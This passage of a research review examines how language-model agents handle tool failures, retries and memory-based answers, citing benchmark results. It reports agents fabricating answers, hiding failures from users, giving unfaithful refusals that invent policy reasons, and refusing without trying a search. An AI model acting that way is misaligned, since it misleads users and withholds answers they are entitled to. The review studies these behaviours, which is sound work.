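*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for Qwen3 models without tools, which give realistic values for p. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-8B got 44.9% right and the larger Qwen3-32B got 53.5%, both without step-by-step reasoning. The table applies the formula to those scores.

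| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Required chance of being right | Value of answering, Qwen3-8B | Value of answering, Qwen3-32B (larger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | +0.17 | +0.30 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.10 | +0.07 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.20 | −0.86 |

At c = 1, the small model should refuse and the larger one should answer. But multiple choice raises both models' scores, since guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. On MuSiQue's multi-hop questions, which offer no options, they scored 4.0% and 7.5%. There, answering from memory would be better than refusing only if the penalty for a wrong answer were very small (c below about 0.04 for the small model and 0.08 for the larger one).

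Whether a model should give up after a tool fails depends on the question as well as the model's average score, because models recall popular facts more reliably than obscure ones. It also depends on how the tool failed. A timeout is unrelated to how obscure a fact is, so it doesn't change the model's chance of knowing the answer. An empty search is more likely when a fact is obscure or doesn't exist, so the model's chance of knowing the answer is then probably below its average.

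Labelling an answer as remembered lowers c, the penalty for a wrong answer, because the user knows to check it. If a label reduces c from 3 to 0.5, the required chance of being right falls from 75% to 33%, and Qwen3-8B's GPQA answers become worth giving. A correct answer is also worth less when labelled, because the user still has to check it. If it is worth v instead of 1, the threshold becomes c/(v + c). With v = 0.8 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 38%, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy is still above it. But if a program extracts the number and discards the sentence around it, nobody reads the label, and the penalty for a wrong answer is as high as before.

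Searching again may be better than answering now or refusing. If the model would otherwise refuse, another query is worthwhile when the chance of finding the answer outweighs the downside of running it. For a casual question, that downside is a few seconds' wait, so even a query with a modest chance of success is usually worthwhile.

### Correct answers lost after failed searches

Żywot and colleagues also found that having tools can make a model fail questions it would otherwise answer correctly. In their system, one Qwen3 model plans the work and delegates it to others that search the web, write code or read files. When every search returned nothing useful, the system sometimes gave up with "insufficient information", although without tools the model might have answered correctly from memory. Their example uses Qwen3-8B and a question about obscure history.

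They didn't measure how often this happened. The nearest figures are the overall GPQA scores, again without step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | No tools | Model calls the tools itself | Model delegates to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44.9% | 39.9% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B (larger) | 53.5% | 47.0% | – |

The researchers attribute the 8B model's drop to indiscriminate searching, which overrides correct knowledge. The larger model lost slightly more, so its better memory didn't prevent the drop. But both drops are net changes that combine answers the models abandoned with answers that a search result spoiled, minus any that the tools improved.

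In one of their examples, Qwen3-8B remembered an identifier correctly, but the search returned a different, wrong one. The system passed the wrong identifier to its code tool, which then computed a wrong final result. A failed search would have done less harm, provided that the model had then relied on its memory.

Taking the search tool away isn't a good remedy, because Qwen3-8B's score on MuSiQue rose from 4.0% to 10.5% when it could call the tools itself. One question asked for the castle in the city where the performer of *Never Too Loud* was formed. Without tools, the model wrongly answered "Tower of London". With them, its first three searches returned nothing, but a refined query identified the band as Danko Jones, from Toronto, and a fifth search found the right castle, Casa Loma. If the model had stopped after the third search and reported that it had found nothing, the report would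 have been true but would have left the user without the answer.

Sometimes the system gave up before any tool had failed. In one case, Qwen3-8B reasoned that it couldn't access a particular version of an online document, and it returned a disclaimer instead of the one-word answer without running a search. This was an unhelpful refusal, since a search would have shown whether the document was available. Żywot and colleagues include it among the cases where step-by-step reasoning made the result worse. By contrast, when a question depended on an attached spreadsheet and the model had no tool to open it, the model replied that it couldn't determine the answer without the data. It was right to stop, because it couldn't have recalled the contents of that file.

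Reasoning before acting helped overall on GPQA when the model delegated its tool calls. Qwen3-8B scored 58.6% this way, compared with 50.0% when it reasoned without tools. When it reasoned and called the tools itself, it scored 45.5%, below its score without tools.

### When an "honest failure" could have been a correct answer

In the RetryRealistic experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, 78.1% of runs with a denied permission ended in what they call an honest failure, although every task had another way to reach the answer. If those alternatives worked, many of the agents gave up too early.

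Other routes probably didn't work well when permission was denied, since only 6.6% of the runs ended with a correct answer. Agents did much better when a tool reported that something was not found, with 58.6% correct answers and 30.3% honest failures, although repeating the call was equally useless there. This is probably because the test software produces a "not found" error only for calls to a particular tool, so another tool may still be able to read the same file. When permission is denied, the operating system blocks the file for every tool.

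The agents could have fixed the problem by changing the file's permissions, but the test normally prohibits that. When Kaynar and colleagues allowed it, correct answers by DeepSeek-V4, a large reasoning model, rose from 9.7% to 81.9% on the same 24 tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, the only small model, went from 0% to 4.2% (three of 72 runs). The rule therefore caused most of DeepSeek-V4's honest failures.

An agent that is denied access to a file should report the denial and ask before changing the permissions, even if it can unlock the file itself, unless the user has already authorised the change. Someone may have restricted the file on purpose, and changing the permissions would override that decision.

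The "honest failure" category also covers more than honest reports of failure. It includes any run in which the agent reports that the data is unavailable, states no result or produces no answer at all. An agent that only says it saved its results to a file has stated no result, so its run can't count as correct even if the file is right. The grading compares the final answer with the right one but doesn't check whether the agent's explanation is true, so an unfaithful refusal could count as an honest failure.

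Kaynar and colleagues found that when agents repeated a visibly failing call three or more times, 82.2% of the 129 runs ended in an honest failure. They conclude that agents that notice a problem and retry mostly end up honest. Some of these agents may instead have used up their 20 steps without answering, which gives the user no explanation.

The researchers first considered sorting runs by behaviour, such as looping, drifting off the task or fabricating, but two language models that judged the same 216 runs chose the same category only 67% of the time. The models agreed on 94% of runs when they chose between correct, fabricated and honest failure. These broader categories are more reliable, but they don't distinguish an agent that stopped after one error from one that tried everything.

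A comparison between models gives some idea of how many honest failures were avoidable. Across all nine faults, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate:

| Model | Honest failures | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (larger) | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 (larger) | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (hosted) | 18.1% | 62.9% |

Each model attempted the same 525 combinations of task, fault and repetition. Llama-3.1-8B's honest failures and DeepSeek-V4's correct answers add up to 122.8% of these combinations, so the two must overlap in at least 22.8%. DeepSeek-V4 therefore found the right answer in at least two-fifths of the cases where Llama-3.1-8B ended in an honest failure. Luck explains some of this, because three of the faults clear up on half of all retries. Llama-3.1-8B may also have been unable to use the route that DeepSeek-V4 found. Reporting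 failure may have been the best response available to the small model, even though the user could have got an answer from a better model.

### Abandoning a correct call after a random timeout

An agent can also give up on a call that was correct. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave models 28 tools with meaningless names such as `fn_3d8a`, so the models had to try each tool to find out what it did. Each episode had five tasks, with up to 100 actions per task. In one condition, every valid call had a 15% chance of returning a timeout message instead of its result. Timeouts didn't count towards the action limit, and because they were random, an immediate retry had an 85% chance of working.

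The researchers recorded how often a model repeated a timed-out call immediately and how often it did so at any later point. Each model attempted 20 episodes per condition. None of the models in this selection is known to be small.

| Model | Repeated at once | Repeated eventually | Episodes completed, no timeouts → timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.8% | 21.9% | 0% → 0% |
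| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.3% | 43.3% | 55% → 35% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19.1% | 27.1% | 0% → 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (hosted) | 12.9% | 18.7% | 100% → 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (hosted) | 71.8% | 78.7% | 100% → 100% |

Toh and colleagues conclude that smaller open models mistake a random fault for evidence that they have misunderstood the tool, and so abandon correct ideas. GPT-OSS-20B is their main example, because it never repeated a timed-out call immediately. But even without timeouts, it failed every task with scrambled names, though it solved an average of 4.5 out of five with ordinary names. The timeouts therefore can't have caused its failures, and it may have had few correct ideas to abandon.

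Qwen3.6-27B provides a better test because it could do the tasks. It completed 11 of 20 episodes without timeouts and 7 with them, a difference that chance could explain. A low retry rate also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has given up on the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash retried less often than Qwen3.6-27B and still completed 17 of 20 episodes.

The benchmark also records when models give up, because they have a command that ends the episode. Across all the conditions with scrambled names, GPT-OSS-20B used this command in every episode it failed, while Claude Sonnet 5 nearly always kept going until it reached the action limit. GPT-5.4, a hosted model, also quit in every episode it failed, so quitting wasn't limited to weaker models.

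Persistence can be just as misplaced. In another condition, some tools swapped names between tasks. Qwen3.6-27B had been using one tool to search for files, but after a swap, calls to the same name returned empty lists. The model treated this as a sign that the file had a slightly different name and kept calling the tool with new search patterns. Changing the query makes sense when a search tool works but finds nothing, but here the model should have given up on the tool and looked for its replacement.

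### How common are invented reasons?

In the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, unfaithful refusals made up between 0% and 1.74% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses to the questions that its tool covered, depending on the prompt. The highest rate came from the neutral prompt. Under the deployment prompt, the rate fell but fabrications increased:

| Prompt | Unfaithful refusals (of 688) | Fabrications (of 688) |
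|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 12 | 58 |
| Deployment | 1 | 96 |

A developer who tracked only invented excuses would have preferred the deployment prompt, although it misled users more often overall.

These refusals are also hard to identify. Sethi and colleagues tried a second language model as a judge, but it never used the "unfaithful refusal" label, and they abandoned the comparison. Judges can also mistake a true statement about a tool's limits for an excuse, which Sethi and colleagues suspect has inflated some published rates of excessive refusal.

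Safety language in a prompt may make invented reasons more common. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) made simulated tools fail without an error message. According to Sethi and colleagues, the study found widespread fabrication, and more unfaithful refusals when the prompt contained added safety language. They don't report the size of that increase. One plausible explanation is that when a prompt is full of rules about privacy and permissions, the model can cite them as the reason for any missing value. The low rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash don't contradict this, because Sethi and colleagues tested instructions to rely on the tool's output and didn't test added safety rules.

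Singh proposes detecting such refusals by checking whether the response fits what the tool returned. If a balance lookup returns nothing and the model replies that privacy rules prevent it from sharing balances, the mismatch is suspicious. But the bank may have such a rule, and then the refusal is correct whether or not the lookup worked. Singh therefore warns that a poorly tuned detector could suppress genuine policy refusals, and advises operators to validate it against their own system prompt.

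## Why do small models repeat a call that has just failed?

Some models abandon a task after one failure, while others send the same call again until they run out of steps. Gumaan published a run in which Qwen2.5-0.5B converted 88 kilometres to miles and then tried to save the result:

`write_file(path='reports/conversion.md', content=str(54.6806))`

The harness returned an error, apparently because it accepts plain values but not expressions such as `str(54.6806)`. The model sent the identical call four more times and reached its limit of six steps. Gumaan chose this task because it produced the most repeats, so the run is an extreme case. But across all 24 tasks, 31% of the model's failed actions were exact copies of an action that had already failed in the same run.

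Gumaan's measurements suggest that small models repeat a failed call because they copy it from the transcript. The harness adds the failed call there word for word, and language models tend to copy text that is already in their input. The more common explanation is that a small model doesn't understand the error message.

### Measuring whether a failure record helps

Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. His main test environment, ToolShed, simulates an office with 12 tools, including one that looks up a contact by name and one that converts units. Each test item stops a task just before a tool call. Gumaan took the correct call and broke it in a fixed way, for example by leaving out an argument, misspelling the tool's name or writing a date in the wrong format. He then calculated, without having the models generate any text, how likely each one was to write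 the broken call, first with no record of a failed attempt and then with that call and its error message in the transcript.

He calls the difference the corrective gain:

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C ⊕ (a, o(fail)))

Here a is the failed call, C is the transcript before the attempt, and o(fail) is the error message. P(a | C) is the probability that the model writes exactly this call next. G is positive if the failure record makes the model less likely to repeat the call, as intended, and negative if it makes a repeat more likely.

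The probability of a call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Gumaan uses natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, so a difference of one nat is a factor of e, or about 2.7, in probability.

The gain was negative for all six models, and each model had a negative gain on at least 90% of the items. It averaged −17.38 nats per call, or about −1.03 nats per token. Since e^1.03 ≈ 2.8, the tokens of the failed call became about 2.8 times as likely on average. Gumaan describes this as a factor of 2.8 in each token's odds, which is nearly the same when the probability is small. A token that was already 90% likely can't become 2.8 times as likely, so other tokens must have risen by more.

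These factors multiply over a whole call, so a rise of 17.38 nats makes the call about 35 million times as likely. Even so, a call that started with a probability of one in a trillion would end up with a probability of only about one in 28,000. Whether the model repeats the call also depends on how likely the alternatives are. Suppose a search tool expects the argument `query`, and the failed call used `q`. If the probability of `q` rises from 1% to 2.8% while `query` stays above 90%, a model that always picks the most likely token will still write `query`.

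### Separating the call's text from the error message

A failure record adds the text of the call to the transcript, and it also marks that call as failed. To separate the two effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, "Call recorded.", which doesn't reveal whether the call worked. The total change then splits into two parts:

copying effect = log P(a | C ⊕ (a, o(neutral))) − log P(a | C)

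message effect = log P(a | C ⊕ (a, o(fail))) − log P(a | C ⊕ (a, o(neutral)))

−G = copying effect + message effect

The term with the neutral message is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels in the sum. The copying effect comes from having the call in the transcript at all, and the message effect comes from marking it as failed. If a model learned from the error, the message effect would be clearly negative.

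In ToolShed, the copying effect averaged 14.5 nats, or 83% of the total. The message effect averaged 2.8 nats and was positive for every model, so each model was more likely to repeat the failed call after an error message than after a neutral one. Gumaan suggests this is because an error message often names the tool and the argument again.

The message "Call recorded." might sound like mild approval, which would make the copying effect look too large. Gumaan therefore repeated the comparison with a message saying that the call had succeeded, generated from the call's arguments so it would make sense. The copying effect was still large, at about 16.6 nats on average. In five of the six models, the failed call was no less likely after an error message than after a success message. The exception was SmolLM2-135M, where the error message lowered the log-probability by about half a nat more.

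Gumaan also tested the three smallest models on program repair, where the failed action is a whole Python function and the error comes from Python itself. The gain was again about −1 nat per token. Here the error message did make the models less likely to repeat the faulty program, but the effect was far too weak to offset the copying. For SmolLM2-360M, the message lowered the log-probability of repeating the program by 0.67 nats, while the copying effect raised it by 71.

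### How often would the models write the same call again?

Gumaan converts the log-probabilities into two measures that are easier to interpret. The normalised repeat probability compares the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones:

R = P(failed) / (P(failed) + P(correct) + P(wrong 1) + P(wrong 2))

The other measure is the share of items on which the model would repeat the failed call exactly under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

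| Model | Rise in log-probability (−G) | Copying effect | Message effect | Normalised repeat probability, before → after | Exact repeats after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 23.9 | 21.7 | 2.2 | 0.14 → 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 18.6 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.12 → 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 13.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 0.01 → 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 21.5 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0% |
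| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.4 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 13.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 | 0.05 → 0.48 | 27% |
| Average | 17.4 | 14.5 | 2.8 | 0.06 → 0.54 | 19% |

None of the models would have written the broken call before the failure, but afterwards they would have repeated it exactly on 19% of items on average. This is a better guide to behaviour than the rise from 0.06 to 0.54. The models could also write something outside the four candidates, so 0.54 doesn't mean that they would repeat the call more than half the time.

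The models vary widely around that average. The three SmolLM2 models account for nearly all the exact repeats, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B had none. Qwen3-0.6B had the largest rise per token of the six models (1.47 nats), but its most likely next action was never the failed call. A model's corrective gain is therefore a poor predictor of how often it will repeat a failed call.

### Rewording the error barely helps

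If the copying explanation is right, whether a model repeats a call should depend little on the wording of the error and more on how many times the call appears. Gumaan tested this with SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B by changing how the transcript recorded the same failure. The table shows the effect on the log-probability of repeating the call, compared with the standard record.

| Change to the transcript | Effect on repeating the call (nats) |
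|---|---|
| Shorten the error to the name of its category | −0.28 (may be chance) |
| Expand the error with the tool's expected arguments and a hint | −0.20 (may be chance) |
| Quote the failed call in the error message | +0.71 |
| Record the same failure twice | +3.33 |
| Record the same failure three times | +4.03 |
| Move the failure before the successful steps | −0.88 |
| Record the failure of a different wrong call instead | −13.71 |

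Even the expanded error, which named the argument the model should have used, made no measurable difference. The effect of quoting the call came mainly from SmolLM2-135M. After the same call had failed twice, another repeat became much more likely, which helps explain why loops are hard to leave.

The last row is a test of whether a failure in the transcript makes wrong calls in general more likely. It doesn't seem to, because most of the effect disappeared when the transcript contained a different failed call. Some of it remained, probably because the two wrong calls were variants of the same correct call and shared most of their text. For the same reason, copying also made the correct call more likely, by 4.3 nats on average, but the failed call gained about 13 nats more than the correct call did. Gumaan's proposed remedies follow from these results, since they remove the failed call's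 text or stop the model from writing it again.

The copying may come from induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a sequence the way it continued earlier in the text. If the transcript contains `search(q=` and the model has just written `search(`, an induction head finds the earlier `search(` and raises the probability of `q`. This helps a model keep names and formats consistent, but it works the same way when the earlier call was followed by an error message. Gumaan cites research on induction heads but didn't look for them in his models, so his evidence for copying comes only from their output probabilities.

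*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in models choosing among ten options with unknown rewards. The more often an option appeared in the transcript, the more likely Gemma2 2B was to choose it, even when its rewards were low. The larger Gemma2 27B mostly avoided this, but it kept choosing the best option it had tried so far and neglected the others.

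### Constructed mistakes and the model's own mistakes

Gumaan wrote the failed calls in ToolShed himself so that every model faced the same ones. They differ in an important way from calls that fail in normal use, because the model has just chosen those calls itself and might never have made the mistakes Gumaan wrote.

*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) repeated the measurement with moves in Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello, using eight models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. For constructed mistakes, the failed move again became more likely on average after it was recorded, by 1.38 nats per token, and nearly all of this increase came from copying. But only four of the eight models clearly showed the effect, and Llama-3.2-1B showed the opposite.

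In an analysis that he hadn't planned, Gumaan then sorted the moves by how likely the model was to play them before the attempt:

| Probability before the attempt | Effect of the failure record (nats per token) | Greedy decoding picks the move, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | +2.62 | 0% → 22% |
| Above 30% | −1.68 | 91% → 38% |

The record raised the probability of unlikely moves and lowered that of likely ones. A move's log-probability after the failure hardly depended on what it had been before, and a one-nat difference between two moves shrank to about 0.18 nats. When the failed move was one of the model's own top three choices, greedy decoding would have chosen it 66% of the time before the attempt and 32% afterwards.

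In these results, the record of a failed move seems to make a model less likely to repeat it if the model already favoured that move, but not by enough. The position and rules that led to the move are still in the input and still favour it. In a tool task, the user's question and the tool descriptions play the same role. Copying keeps the failed action from losing as much probability as it should, and can also lead a model into mistakes it wouldn't otherwise have made.

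The ToolShed results seem to fit this pattern. The rise was largest for calls that a model would be unlikely to make, such as writing to a protected system file (30 to 52 nats), and smallest for more natural mistakes, such as giving a tool a single piece of text instead of a list (1 to 19 nats). Qwen2.5-0.5B would have repeated only 3% of the constructed calls, but 31% of its own failed actions in the free runs were repeats. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a loop of five identical failures counts as four repeats, but they suggest that the model is more likely to repeat its own mistakes than mistakes someone else has put in the transcript.

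Gumaan didn't repeat the analysis by prior probability on tool calls, so nobody knows whether a failure record would also make a model's own failed searches less likely. He is the sole author of both papers, and he also built ToolShed and wrote its error messages. He ran the original items again on different hardware and got the same result for SmolLM2-135M, which checks the calculation but isn't an independent replication. His models are also very small, and neither paper tests models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which many people use as agents.

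### Repetition in larger models

The hosted models that Kraishan tested often went back to the same tool, but they rarely repeated identical calls in a loop. The table shows how often they called one tool at least three times in a row after a fault, and how often those calls were identical.

| Fault | Same tool, three or more times | Identical call, three or more times |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 21.4% | 1.1% |
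| Missing tool | 12.5% | 1.1% |
| Renamed parameter | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Corrupted value | 22.2% | 0.8% |

In most of these sequences, the model therefore changed the arguments between calls, which is often the right way to continue. Some sequences may have been unrelated to the fault, since a task can require several calls to one tool. Kraishan doesn't report how often such sequences occur in fault-free runs, which would show how many were unrelated. The rate was highest after corrupted values, the fault that models detected least often, so at least some of those calls were probably a normal part of the task.

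The low rate of identical calls is partly due to the test's design. Each fault occurred only once, so a model that repeated a call after a timeout would get the result and have no reason to repeat it again. But in ToolShed, a broken call stays broken, so a model can fail in the same way until it runs out of steps.

Kraishan's count also leaves out single retries. He separately recorded whether the first action after the fault differed from the failed one, and it did in 66% to 93% of trials, depending on the model. The remaining 7% to 34% should be mostly immediate identical retries, which would be correct after a timeout but useless after a renamed parameter.

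Size alone doesn't prevent repetition. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) counted the questions on which an agent repeated a call with the same arguments. On multi-hop questions that required Wikipedia searches, Gemini-3-Flash did this on 45.5% of questions and GPT-5-mini on 39.5%, but GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B-A22B did so on less than 1%. When the search tool was limited to a single result, so that it failed more often, the rate for Gemini-3-Flash rose to 66.9%. In one run, the model searched for "What were the occupations of John Schlesinger?", got an error and sent the same query again.

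Gemini-3-Flash repeated failed calls much less, at a rate of 13.9% with the reduced search tool, when it wrote a complete plan in advance and revised it only after a failure. The failed calls were still in its input when it revised the plan, so copying can't fully explain the difference. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to write all the remaining steps makes a model reconsider its approach, whereas a model that writes one step at a time can just retry the last one.

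### When is a retry worthwhile?

An identical retry can only help if the failure is temporary. A local calculator that rejects `2% of 390,000` will reject it every time, so the model has to write `0.02 * 390000` instead. None of the constructed errors in ToolShed could resolve on their own, so every exact repeat of those calls would have been wasted.

Often the model can't tell which kind of failure it has met, but each failed retry is evidence that the problem is permanent. Suppose there is a probability t that the failure is transient, and that a transient failure clears up on each retry with probability r. After k failed retries, the probability that it is transient has fallen to:

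P(transient) = t(1 − r)^k / (t(1 − r)^k + 1 − t)

The probability that the next retry works is r times this probability. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, r is 50%. The next table uses that value and assumes that, before any retry, the failure is equally likely to be transient or permanent.

| Retry | Chance that the failure is transient | Chance that this retry works |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 25% |
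| Second | 33% | 17% |
| Third | 20% | 10% |
| Fourth | 11% | 6% |

Retrying a failed search once takes little time and has a fair chance of success, but by the fourth retry the model should be doing something else. A clear error message changes the initial estimate of whether a retry will work. A "504 Gateway Timeout" is almost certainly temporary, so a second or third retry is still reasonable. The error "unexpected keyword argument 'q'" will almost certainly recur until the model corrects the call, so it should do that immediately.

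Kaynar and colleagues wrote similar rules for a second model that supervises the agent. The supervisor should allow one or two retries after a timeout, a network error or a locked database, and none after a denied permission or a missing login. If a file isn't found, the agent should list the folder to find the right name. If data is malformed or incomplete, the agent may retry once and should then treat the data as unavailable. That retry can't succeed in their tests, where such data stays damaged, but it could with a real tool.

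The agents seldom kept repeating a call that could not succeed. In 86% of the runs with a permanent fault, they repeated the same visibly failing call at most once, and 45.1% of those runs ended with a correct answer. Only 19.0% of runs with two retries ended correctly, and 10.9% of those with three or more. The retries wasted steps, but they may not have caused most of the wrong or missing answers, because agents retried unusually often after denied permissions and missing logins, and those tasks were harder to complete whatever the agent tried.

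Even when a failure is transient, the second attempt may go worse than the first because the failed one is still in the transcript. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models a task as a sequence of T calls that must all succeed. Each call fails with probability ε₀ in a clean transcript and with a higher probability ε₁ after a failed attempt, so the chance of completing the task is:

p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T on the first attempt, and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T after a failure

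According to Gumaan, Yang estimates from results on a coding benchmark that a call's failure rate on a retry (ε₁) is about 7.1 times its rate on the first attempt (ε₀). If each call in the two-step Iceland task failed 2% of the time at first, the chance of completing the task would fall from 96% on the first attempt to about 74% on the retry. A ratio from coding tasks may not apply to searches, and retries can also look worse because harder tasks need them more often. But a developer who assumes that retries are as likely to succeed as first attempts will probably allow too many retries.

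Repeating a search or a calculation does no harm beyond the time it takes. But when a tool that places orders or sends messages times out, the action may have gone through and only the confirmation been lost. The agent should then check whether the order or message went through before it repeats the call.

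## Do larger models and reasoning models handle tool failure better?

According to Gumaan, developers who see a small model repeat a failed call usually expect a stronger one to recover. Testing this requires models of different sizes from the same family, because models from different developers also differ in their training. Even then, a larger model may get more answers right after a tool failure only because it gets more right in general.

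Several experiments include two sizes of one family:

| Behaviour | Family and sizes | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required tool (ToolFailBench) | Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 28.5% | 18.6% |
| Skipped a required tool (ToolFailBench) | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 20.6% | 24.2% |
| Ignored the tool's result (ToolFailBench) | Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Ignored the tool's result (ToolFailBench) | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 30.4% | 11.2% |
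| Knew a fact without tools (Calderon and colleagues) | Gemma 3, 4B and 27B | 14.6% | 45.8% |
| Repeated a timed-out call at once (ScrambleToolBench) | GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Model size affected memory most. It affected skipping less, and the larger Llama skipped slightly more often than the smaller one. Model family can matter more than size, since Llama-3.1-70B ignored results about twice as often as Qwen2.5-7B. But only the last row involves a tool that failed, and both models did badly there.

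### Results by model in RetryRealistic

Kaynar and colleagues gave each of four models the same 525 runs with a planned fault. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows fabrications as a share of the runs that didn't end in a correct answer.

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated, if not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
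| Llama-3.1-70B (larger) | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 (larger) | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (hosted) | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |

Only the comparison between the two Llama models comes close to isolating the effect of size. The larger model gave more correct answers and fabricated less, but more than half of the drop in fabrications came from failing less often. When it didn't reach the correct answer, it fabricated 28% of the time, compared with 32% for the smaller 8B model, a difference that could be due to chance.

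The 70B model may have a higher recovery rate because it is better at the tasks, not because it handles faults better. Kaynar and colleagues also ran every task without a fault, but they don't break those results down by model, so their results don't show whether this is the case.

The other differences between models could have several causes. DeepSeek-V4 comes from a different developer than the Llamas and is a reasoning model, and the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 isn't public. Still, comparing these two shows that similarly capable models can differ in honesty. Haiku answered correctly almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. Haiku's failures were also more likely to be false answers than those of any of the other three models, including the small one.

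Partial data was the most dangerous fault for every model, and Llama-3.1-8B wasn't clearly the worst at handling it. Kaynar and colleagues call a fault fabrication-prone for a model if at least 30% of its runs end in fabrication and fabrications outnumber honest failures. Partial data was fabrication-prone for Llama-3.1-70B and Claude Haiku 4.5, but Llama-3.1-8B failed honestly more often than it fabricated, possibly because a weaker agent gets stuck before it can add up the incomplete rows. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial data, about five times its overall rate.

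The researchers conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. In their analysis, the fault explains 6.1% of the variation in whether a run ends in fabrication, and the model explains 3.8%. Both shares are small, and they depend on which faults and models the researchers chose. The model's share would be smaller in a test of four equally capable models and larger if the models varied more in capability.

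Concealed failures are also common in a broader set of models. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 popular language models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools or mismatched sources. The agents typically hid the failure by guessing, running unsupported simulations, substituting another source or fabricating.

### Does size help beyond general ability?

To separate resilience from general ability, researchers can calculate how much of its normal score a model keeps when tools fail:

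R = score with faults / score without faults

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe et al., 2026) used this ratio to compare GPT-OSS-20B with GPT-OSS-120B, neither of which is a small model. The agents reached their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between models and tools. Each model attempted 25 tasks three times in each of three agent frameworks, and a language model scored the results out of 10.

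The researchers based their mix of faults on problem reports from 1,774 public MCP projects. About 91% of the faults in this mix are permanent and about 71% are explicit errors. People are more likely to report a fault that keeps coming back, so the mix is probably harsher than normal use.

With these faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23, or about 40% of the score without faults. The two models' ratios differed by only 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37, which is wide compared with that 40%. The study found no sign that the larger model was more resilient, but the data would also fit a considerable advantage or disadvantage.

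The larger model finished a smaller share of runs with faults (91.1% compared with 95.6%), but this is weak evidence that larger models handle faults worse. It also finished a slightly smaller share of runs without faults (96.9% compared with 99.1%), and it had more faults per run (4.6 compared with 3.9). Of its 20 unfinished runs with faults, 18 hit the 50-minute time limit, and a larger model probably takes longer to write the same text on the consumer Apple hardware used. When the larger model did finish, its answers scored higher (3.68 compared with 3.26).

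A model can also score well by answering from memory instead of recovering from the fault. In one run, GPT-OSS-120B converted units without using the tool's results, and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its choice of tools. Iannillo and colleagues found 27 such runs among 450 with faults and 21 among 450 without, so the faults weren't the main cause. But a larger model usually remembers more, which could make it look more resilient than it is.

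The choice of framework may matter more than model size. When tools failed, agents built on the other two frameworks lost 0.8 to 0.9 points more than those built on LangChain. Only one of these differences was statistically significant, and only barely. The framework with the significant difference also exposed its agents to more faults, an average of 8.6 per run compared with 2.3 for LangChain.

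Sethi and colleagues measured how much more often the same two GPT-OSS models and two hosted Gemini models fabricated under the deployment prompt, which told them to rely on the tool's value.

| Model | Rise in fabrications, neutral → deployment prompt |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15.3 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.5 points |

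The instruction had a larger effect on GPT-OSS-20B than on GPT-OSS-120B. These figures don't show how often each model fabricated, because a 15-point rise could be from 5% to 20% or from 40% to 55%. Sethi and colleagues report higher absolute rates for the smaller models but don't give the rates for the two GPT-OSS models.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. In Iannillo and colleagues' test, an honest report that a tool failed leaves the task incomplete, so it can lower the score just as a fabrication can. A larger model could therefore be more honest after a failure without keeping more of its score.

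Zhu and colleagues estimated how model size affects performance across six open-weight models in ToolMaze, none of them small. For each tenfold increase in total parameters, success without faults rose by 17.85 percentage points, while recovery from faults rose by only 4.88. They conclude that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly than the ability to do the tasks.

That estimate is less certain than it looks, because the six models come from four developers. The only two from the same series show a different pattern:

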